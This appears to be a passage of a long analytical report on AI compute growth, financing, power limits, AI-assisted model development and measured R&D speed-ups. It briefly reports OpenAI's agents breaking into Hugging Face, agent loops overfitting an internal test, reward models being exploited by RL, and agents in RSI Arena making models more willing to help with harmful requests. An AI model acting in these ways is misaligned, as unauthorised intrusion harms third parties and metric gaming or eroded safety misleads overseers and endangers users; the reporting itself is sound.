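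Faster economic growth would not delay the ceiling on AI spending by much. Even if world output grew 20% a year, the top of the range Amodei has suggested, a 70% yearly rise in AI spending would bring it to 10% of output in 2033, less than two years later than in the table. Spending would still be growing much faster than the economy.

Reaching the ceiling would not stop progress. Epoch says there is "no reason to expect a progress 'wall'", because companies would keep buying chips and the chips would keep improving. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then goes flat while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If the old chips stay in use, the total stock of computing power still grows by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. Growth slows markedly, but each year still adds more computing power than the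 year before.

### Can AI revenue pay for it?

The usual reply to worries about spending is that AI revenue pays for the expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The essay concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading companies' compute in the near term.

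Its evidence is a set of loans for Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion, with Google backing part of the rent.

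Anthropic therefore didn't need $35 billion in cash. At about 6% interest over five years, the chips cost it roughly $8 billion a year, which it can afford on revenue of $47 billion. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. On the same terms, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost about $160 billion a year, before rent and electricity. That is more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning in the first half of 2026. Revenue has to keep growing very fast to repay the loans.

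Serving customers also uses chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a structural problem for AI companies' profit margins, since each new customer adds to their compute bill. The companies often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, so they risk losing money on capacity they don't need or losing customers who hit usage limits.

The Information disagreed with Epoch and called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. Its account introduced a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out chips and have to borrow heavily to buy them. Both could be right about different borrowers, because Google and Broadcom guarantee only some companies' debts. The largest technology companies are also running short of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would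 overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

Revenue growth is a good reason to doubt that funding will run out in 2027. It does little to show that investment can keep growing as a share of world output, because AI revenue is also part of somebody's spending. That revenue can support investment of 5 or 10% of world output only if AI produces or saves something of comparable value.

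### Power, memory and chip factories

However much AI companies spend, they can't get chips or electricity faster than suppliers can expand production. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months and its electrical power every ten, so computing power per watt has risen by about 43% a year. If that continues and the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its demand for electricity will grow about 1.8-fold a year.

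At the start of 2026, AI data centres worldwide could draw roughly 30 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak. Growth of 1.8-fold a year would add about 25 gigawatts in 2026 and 45 in 2027. Epoch's import records suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the country would add 18 gigawatts in 2026 and 32 in 2027. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says it can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. He concludes that power won't be a problem. If compute keeps growing at its present rate, 20 gigawatts would be enough for 2026 but not for 2027.

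The consulting firm McKinsey projects demand for 156 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, at a total cost of about $7 trillion, The Information reports. The projection implies that AI's growth will slow, though it is often cited as a sign of enormous growth. Even if all of that capacity served AI, AI's power capacity would grow by about 39% a year from 2026 and its compute would roughly double each year. At the present rate of growth, AI would need 156 gigawatts before the end of 2028.

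Local opposition is harder to express as a growth rate. A data centre needs land, permits and a large grid connection, so when residents block one site, the developer can't simply move to the next field. Anthropic's projects reduce this risk by spreading construction across five sites and several developers. Opposition would slow overall growth only if it spread faster than developers could find other sites, including abroad.

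Patel expects shortages of memory and processor chips to limit AI by 2030, with memory the more pressing shortage. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. Joining the two requires a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were already the bottleneck in 2025, while the supply of processors was not. Rental prices for AI chips then rose by about 30% in 2026, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply.

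Supply is still growing quickly, though. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Raw computing power also understates how much more work the chips can do. Epoch's measure of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

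Long construction times could slow growth even where no input is scarce. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will fund expansion in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking that each works before funding the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. If each tenfold step takes two years, compute can grow at most 3.2-fold a year, and if it takes three, at most 2.2-fold. The limit isn't strict, because lenders sometimes commit before seeing results, as Anthropic's loans show. But larger projects tend to take longer, and they lose more money if they fail.

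### Slowing down by choice

AI companies can also slow down deliberately, and in 2026 OpenAI briefly did. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access. In August it announced that it had paused part of its RL training for two weeks. As background, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules.

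Such pauses are too short to change any long-run trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 6% in two weeks.

According to The National's summary, Amodei argued in a September essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was improving faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and that developers should slow down enough for safety research and independent testing to catch up. But Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Zvi. The essay therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic has slowed down or plans to do so alone.

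OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar appeal that month in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that early results on reasoning had convinced him in 2023 that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He said no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

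In November he proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity, the measure of pretraining error that OpenAI had just published, until they could monitor their models better. One possible condition for going lower is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Later limits would follow, each with its own condition.

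A limit on compute gets weaker every year, because better methods let developers train stronger models with the same compute. A limit on perplexity avoids this problem, since it applies however a developer achieves the improvement. But it covers only pretraining, so a company could stay within it and still make its models far more capable through RL and longer reasoning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki's proposal allows for this by combining perplexity with "other measurements", which he hasn't specified. The proposal also leaves open what the first safety condition would be, how to measure it and who would check, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes.

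AI companies could keep earning the revenue that pays for compute even if progress on new models slows. The National points out that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025, by one Federal Reserve estimate, so businesses could do much more with the models they already have. A slowdown may worry lenders more, because they have been lending on the expectation of very fast growth, and much of the recent growth came from better coding models.

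If developers do slow their growth in compute, charts of AI progress against time will flatten even if scaling still works, and some people will take that as proof that scaling has failed. In the earlier numerical example, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a developer that holds compute at 27 units for a year scores 54.3 at both the start and the end. The next tenfold increase would still add 10 points. On a chart of score against compute, the developer would stay at the same point and the trend would be unchanged.

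The same chart would show if a company was attributing a slowdown to caution when the real cause was disappointing results. Readers can't make this check with OpenAI's published figures, which give each model's error but not the compute used to train it.

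## How do current models help build their successors?

If growth in compute slows, progress will depend more on better methods and data, and existing models already help produce both. They are used at every stage of making a new model, from choosing its training text to testing it. People still set the goals and decide what counts as success.

### From training text to the next idea

| Stage | What an existing model does | What people still do |
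|---|---|---|
| Training text | Grades web pages, rewords documents, writes worked solutions | Choose the sources and the grading standard |
| Code | Writes most of it and checks changes for bugs | Set the aims, review the work |
| Low-level software | Rewrites routines and times them | Supply the correctness tests |
| Experiments | Runs them and designs some of them | Choose the problem and the scoring |
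| RL tasks | Builds practice environments and checking programs | Decide which skills to train |
| Grading answers | Scores answers that no program can check | Write the standards |
| Testing the new model | Runs tests and looks for weaknesses | Decide what to test and whether to release |
| What to try next | Suggests next steps | Set the direction |

The least visible way current models help is by selecting training text. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Grading their full collection of 15 trillion tokens this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small program to imitate Llama's grades and used it instead. They kept the 1.3 trillion tokens that scored 3 or more. A small model trained on this selection scored 37% on a broad knowledge exam, against 33% for one trained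 on the same amount of text from the full collection.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a separate Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. According to Der Spiegel (2026), developers still have to check the code line by line because models too often invent something that doesn't work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

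Claude can also run research projects once someone has defined them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

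Models also build tasks for RL. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used an agent to create more than 1,800 practice environments. The agent filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and then wrote a task with a solution and a program to check answers. It made the tasks harder step by step. This could weaken the objection that developers must laboriously build tasks for one field after another, though only in fields where a program can check the answer.

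Choosing what to try next is the stage that depends most on people. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, 51% is a low score. The improvement between models is more interesting, but with 129 cases chance could account for several points of it, and the judge was from the same model family as the models it rated.

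### Turning long reasoning into quick answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek described a test of this method in its *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025). R1, a large reasoning model, produced most of a set of about 800,000 worked examples, and DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate them. One student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it scored 47%. In this test, distillation took less compute and produced a better model than reinforcement learning did, though the student still scored below R1, which reached 79.8%.

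Ordinary distillation spreads ability to smaller models without raising the best model's ability. Raising it requires a teacher better than any existing model, which a developer can get by giving an existing model more time to reason. The developer keeps the good answers and trains the next model to produce them with less reasoning. That model can then reason at length from a higher starting point, and the cycle repeats.

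*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. A neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. Training the network to suggest those better moves itself made the next search stronger. By the end of training, the network and search together had a rating of 5,185. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had used both a network and search to beat the European champion two years earlier.

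The method needs a reliable way to tell which answers are good, because repetition alone strengthens whichever answer was already more common. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and reasons for longer by taking the majority of 25 independent attempts. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. If the next model learns to give that majority answer immediately, the majority of 25 of its attempts will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But on questions where the first model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 15% of the time, and the next round makes the error almost certain. Real attempts aren't independent, so both changes would be slower. In Go, the rules decide who won, and language models need something equivalent, such as a program that checks the final answer.

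Where the method works, long reasoning only has to be done once, during training. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same FrontierMath score, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

### Using a model as the judge

AI feedback replaces some or all of the human ratings used in training with a model's ratings. Anthropic introduced a well-known version in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A model writes two answers to a request. A judge model then reads both, together with a written principle such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and gives the probability that each is better. Many such comparisons train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r such that

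P(A is better than B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better, A's score should be ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B's. RL then uses these scores as rewards. In Anthropic's experiment, people still provided the comparisons for helpfulness, while the model judged harmlessness.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, and RL exploits its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a small reward model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. A better reward model delays this problem, which is one way a stronger model can help train the next one.

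### AlphaEvolve and automated search

In automated search, a model proposes changes to a program and a test picks out the best results. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person first supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which "mutates" them into new candidates. The evaluator scores them, the best join the population, and the cycle repeats. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the selection also protects variety, for example by letting groups of programs evolve separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the population.

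*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reports measured savings from a Google DeepMind system of the same name. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. It also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do this kind of tuning, which might have taken engineers months. The system runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped make the training of its own successors slightly faster.

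Speeding up one part of training can have little effect on the total time. Making a routine 23% faster, for example, cuts its running time by 19%. If that saves 1% of total training time, the routine took up only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than about 5%. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1% saving is equivalent to about two days of growth. It would take many such savings across the system to noticeably change the pace of progress.

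Speedups are much larger on code that nobody has tuned. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A 52-fold gain is unlikely in the software that trains Claude itself, because engineers have been improving it for years.

People also do much of the preparation for a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. The search itself may also add less than it seems to. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues on evolving an agent's harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. With equal feedback and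 inference compute, evolving the harness didn't consistently beat letting the model use more compute on each answer, and the improvements carried over poorly to new tasks.

### A-Evolve-Training, a complete small loop

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a loop that covers most of these stages. The Amazon researchers let AI agents run the post-training (everything after pretraining) of a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron model. They entered the resulting model in a public contest on logic puzzles, such as finding the hidden rule behind a set of bit manipulations or equations.

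The campaign took several weeks and had four rounds. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same training software, which people had written and checked. One agent left the recipe unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a new training schedule. Each agent edited the code, launched its own training runs, fixed failures and reported the scores. Another agent collected the reports and looked up the contest scores, and a final agent rewrote the search policy for the next round. This last agent had to follow rules it couldn't edit, including one that made the contest score the deciding measure.

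| Round | What the agents concentrated on | Internal test | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Baseline written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining the improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | The weakest kind of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes likely to transfer to the contest | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry at the time scored 0.87. The agents' model ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 and closed six of the seven points between the baseline and the top entry.

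In the third round, the agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points, but the contest score rose by only one, the same failure that Gao and his co-authors had measured. In another test, agents trained less on equations, which lowered the internal score on them without hurting the contest score. The loop detected the problem, and its next search policy included instructions to distrust gains on the internal test and to look for changes that helped in the contest even if they lowered the internal score.

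The final contest score of 0.86 is probably somewhat too high, because the loop read the score after every round and used it to choose what to do next, even though Shi and colleagues call it "held-out". Contests of this kind normally use separate hidden questions for the final ranking. The researchers acknowledge that the result comes from a single campaign, with one model and one contest. They also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

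A-Evolve-Training isn't recursive in the strict sense either. The 30-billion-parameter model never trained anything, and the other models that acted as the agents were no better at research in round four than in round one. Each round also started from the original software, not the previous winner. An earlier design had imitated a human team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation that built on one another's unfinished work. It failed because unnoticed variations piled up until nobody could tell which change had helped. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a newer loop in which each round starts from the previous round's model, with a record of failed ideas so that the agents don't repeat them.

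Results from smaller attempts can be uneven. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that trained a 4-billion-parameter model for GPQA, a science exam with four choices per question. The first version scored zero on a trial because of the way it wrote its answers. The agent found the problem and changed the format of the training data, after which the model scored 30.1% on the full exam. The agent debugged its work competently, but the model's score was only five points better than random guessing.

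Good benchmark scores don't guarantee a good model. *RSI Arena* (2026) had agents develop models from start to finish, then asked people to compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The model with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in these comparisons. Nvidia's own version of the model got the highest rating, 1,182 against 1,161 for an agent-built rival, but the two were level after adjusting for answer length and formatting, an impressive result for the agents. However, safety wasn't part of the task, and three of the models became more willing than the base model to help with harmful requests.

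### Do models trained on model output get worse?

One objection is that errors should build up when models learn from other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

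When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears on average once in a body of text of a certain size. Even a model that has learned the right frequency has a 37% chance of leaving that fact out when it writes the same amount of text. The next model, trained on that text, then can't learn it. Common phrases survive, so each generation has less variety than the one before.

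This happened under conditions that developers can avoid. Each model learned only from the previous model's text, and nobody removed the bad passages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, the decline was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two policies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Under the first, each generation's text replaces all earlier text. Under the second, it joins the earlier text, including the original human writing. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could calculate the error exactly in the first case and prove a limit in the second. If the first generation's error is 1, then after n generations it is n if the data are replaced, and no more than

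1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

if they accumulate. After 100 generations, replacement gives an error of 100, while accumulation gives at most 1.64. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Accumulation has a cost, though, because the body of text keeps growing, and a developer with a fixed budget can train on less and less of the original.

Checking the text does more than slow the decline, because it adds information that the model didn't have. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 93% of the accepted solutions are correct, and a model trained on them can become better than the one that wrote them. If the checker instead accepts 60% of the wrong ones, as a model judging its own work might, that share falls to 70%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the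 success of every kind of self-improvement depends on how reliable its signal is, whether the signal comes from a proof checker or a reward model.

Companies have trained on model-written text for years while their models kept improving, so collapse isn't inevitable. The objection is still reasonable for work that nobody can check easily. Testing only for correctness also doesn't keep outputs varied. Qwen used fewer different methods after RL, which may be a mild form of the same problem. Developers can add outside data, including the results of new experiments and records of how people use the models, but collecting it is slower than generating text.

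### Today's systems on a five-level scale

The Chinese five-level scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan, Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with 35 authors, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The scale runs from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots that learn reusable skills, places its own loop at the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth.

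By this standard, most systems in use are near the bottom. Coding agents make improvements that people ask for. So does AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs but doesn't choose the problem or the evaluator. A-Evolve-Training ranks higher because it changed its own search policy. That is a small step towards the fifth level, but people had set the rules for changing the policy, the starting software and the measure of success.

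To reach the fifth level, a system would have to get better at improving things, and a better product doesn't prove that. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes this distinction for robots and recommends comparing the original and revised improvement processes directly. Nobody has done this for A-Evolve-Training. Its contest score rose by one point in the last round, after the search policy changed, which was the same gain as in the round before. A scale Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 reserves the term "strong" self-improvement for systems whose ability to improve has increased. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that no deployed system has convincingly reached that point.

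Peter Bentley's criticism of self-improving AI is only partly right. The evidence supports him on the need for real-world testing, since the agents in *RSI Arena* made some models less safe though no one had asked them to. He is also partly right that better hardware is needed. Better training recipes can improve a model on the same chips, as A-Evolve-Training did, but trying out recipes takes a lot of compute. IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) reports that the Chinese preprint also treats compute as a constraint. Both points are reasons to expect self-improvement to be slow and to need people, but they don't justify calling it "nonsense", as he does.

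The long history of computers refining their own performance, which he also cites, is a poor guide if success depends on the model's capability, and one experiment suggests that it does. STOP, a program by Zelikman and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to improve other programs and then to improve itself. *Dalek* recounts that STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with a weaker model.

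## How much have models sped up AI development so far?

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster AI development has become. The best outside estimate comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. That estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for it. Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains in their own work, but even if those gains are real, they could raise the company's overall pace by far less.

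Suppose that AI makes 80% of a team's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the faster part and 20 for the rest. The team finishes in 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before, and spends most of that time on work that AI hasn't sped up. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s),

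where p is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of working time AI affects | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The formula uses the share of working time that AI affects, not the share of code it writes. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code, AI affects 24% of their work. Even if AI writes the code instantly, researchers become only about 1.3 times as fast, and less if they have to check it.

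The same rule is a quick test of larger claims. For someone to do their old job four times as fast, AI must affect at least 75% of it, and for twelve times as fast, at least 92%.

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review became a bottleneck at the company. Its employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than it could pursue.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic's records attribute 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. Its executives have publicly given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

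The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, asked what the eightfold rise implies about researchers' total output. If coding used to take half their time, and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding alone can at most double their output and the amount of useful code they produce. So either the other work has sped up too, people are using code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

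The answer depends heavily on how well code can replace other work. Economists often model partial replacement by multiplying the inputs, each raised to a power:

output = code^a × other work^(1−a),

where a is the share of time that coding used to take. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2.8 if coding took half the time and 1.7 if it took a quarter. If every part of the job sped up eightfold, the gain would be eightfold, and if the extra code were useless there would be no gain at all.

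Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years' salary.

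Anthropic also tracks the share of coding sessions that Claude finishes without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, that share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month.

Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up model-training code. Each model gets the same task, which makes the results easier to compare. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026, though neither figure applies to real training.

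Models are further behind on research judgement. Mythos Preview's 64% success rate at suggesting better next steps came from moments when researchers had gone off course. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held for all decisions, researchers would have to choose badly about two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview's suggestions to be preferred more often than their own. This is only a rough calculation, because Anthropic deliberately picked both kinds of moments, but it suggests that in spring 2026 the model was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for researchers.

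In September, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure for August was 26%, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% were a share of working time, and that work no longer took any human time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with much of the other 74%.

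In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how much time the system saves. Agents still often failed at OpenAI's longer tasks, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

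OpenAI's researchers quickly took up coding agents, according to the company's usage figures. In late March the median researcher used $14 of computation a day on them, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. By mid-August the median was more than $600 a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each passed $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of human labour. That includes time spent on failures, so it doesn't mean that agents did the work of three extra people for each researcher.

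Researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them, on average, than at any earlier point since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it had much more compute by then, which could explain part of the rise. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

A drop in requests for technical help at OpenAI may be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical-support channel fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The drop suggests that agents removed a real delay. OpenAI calls the acceleration meaningful but expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than its measures of activity.

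### Why people overestimate their own speed-up

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Random assignment avoids a common error, because people left to choose use AI for the tasks that suit it best. When they could use AI, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

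The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that the study couldn't properly explain the gap. Quentin Anthony, a participant, offered one reason. He compared using a model to pressing a button that might solve everything at once, which is more fun than doing the hard work, even if the button rarely works.

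The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because models have improved enormously since then. The developers in the trial also knew their projects very well, so they needed less help. Their mistaken beliefs about their own speed are more relevant now, because most later evidence on individual speed-ups is people's own estimates. The developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed, but the real figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated by roughly 40%. Nobody knows whether the error is the same size with better tools.

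In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected this difference. A person who can make charts in a tenth of the time will make more of them, and the extra ones usually matter less.

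Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Only 3% gave answers so inconsistent that METR would have removed them. But consistent answers can still be too high, and METR saw some reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company limited the question to the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's research on how people overestimate such gains.

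In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already said that an earlier survey by the company provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things.

| People | Date | Gain they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers in METR's trial | 2025 | 20% faster (in fact 19% slower) |
| Respondents to METR's survey | March 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
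| Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | 4 times the output |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | about 6 times the productivity |
| Anthropic staff using its best internal model | October 2026 | about 12 times the productivity |

The last two figures come from The Indian Express, which gives the October average and reports it was double the earlier one. METR collected them partly through informal Slack polls and considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

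By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain means that at least 92% of a person's former work takes almost no time. That isn't impossible, since Anthropic has described direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, but it would leave hardly any time for checking results, waiting for experiments or meeting colleagues. More likely, people were thinking of the tasks where the model helps most.

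### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate the speed-up of the whole company from how fast its models were improving. METR studied test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

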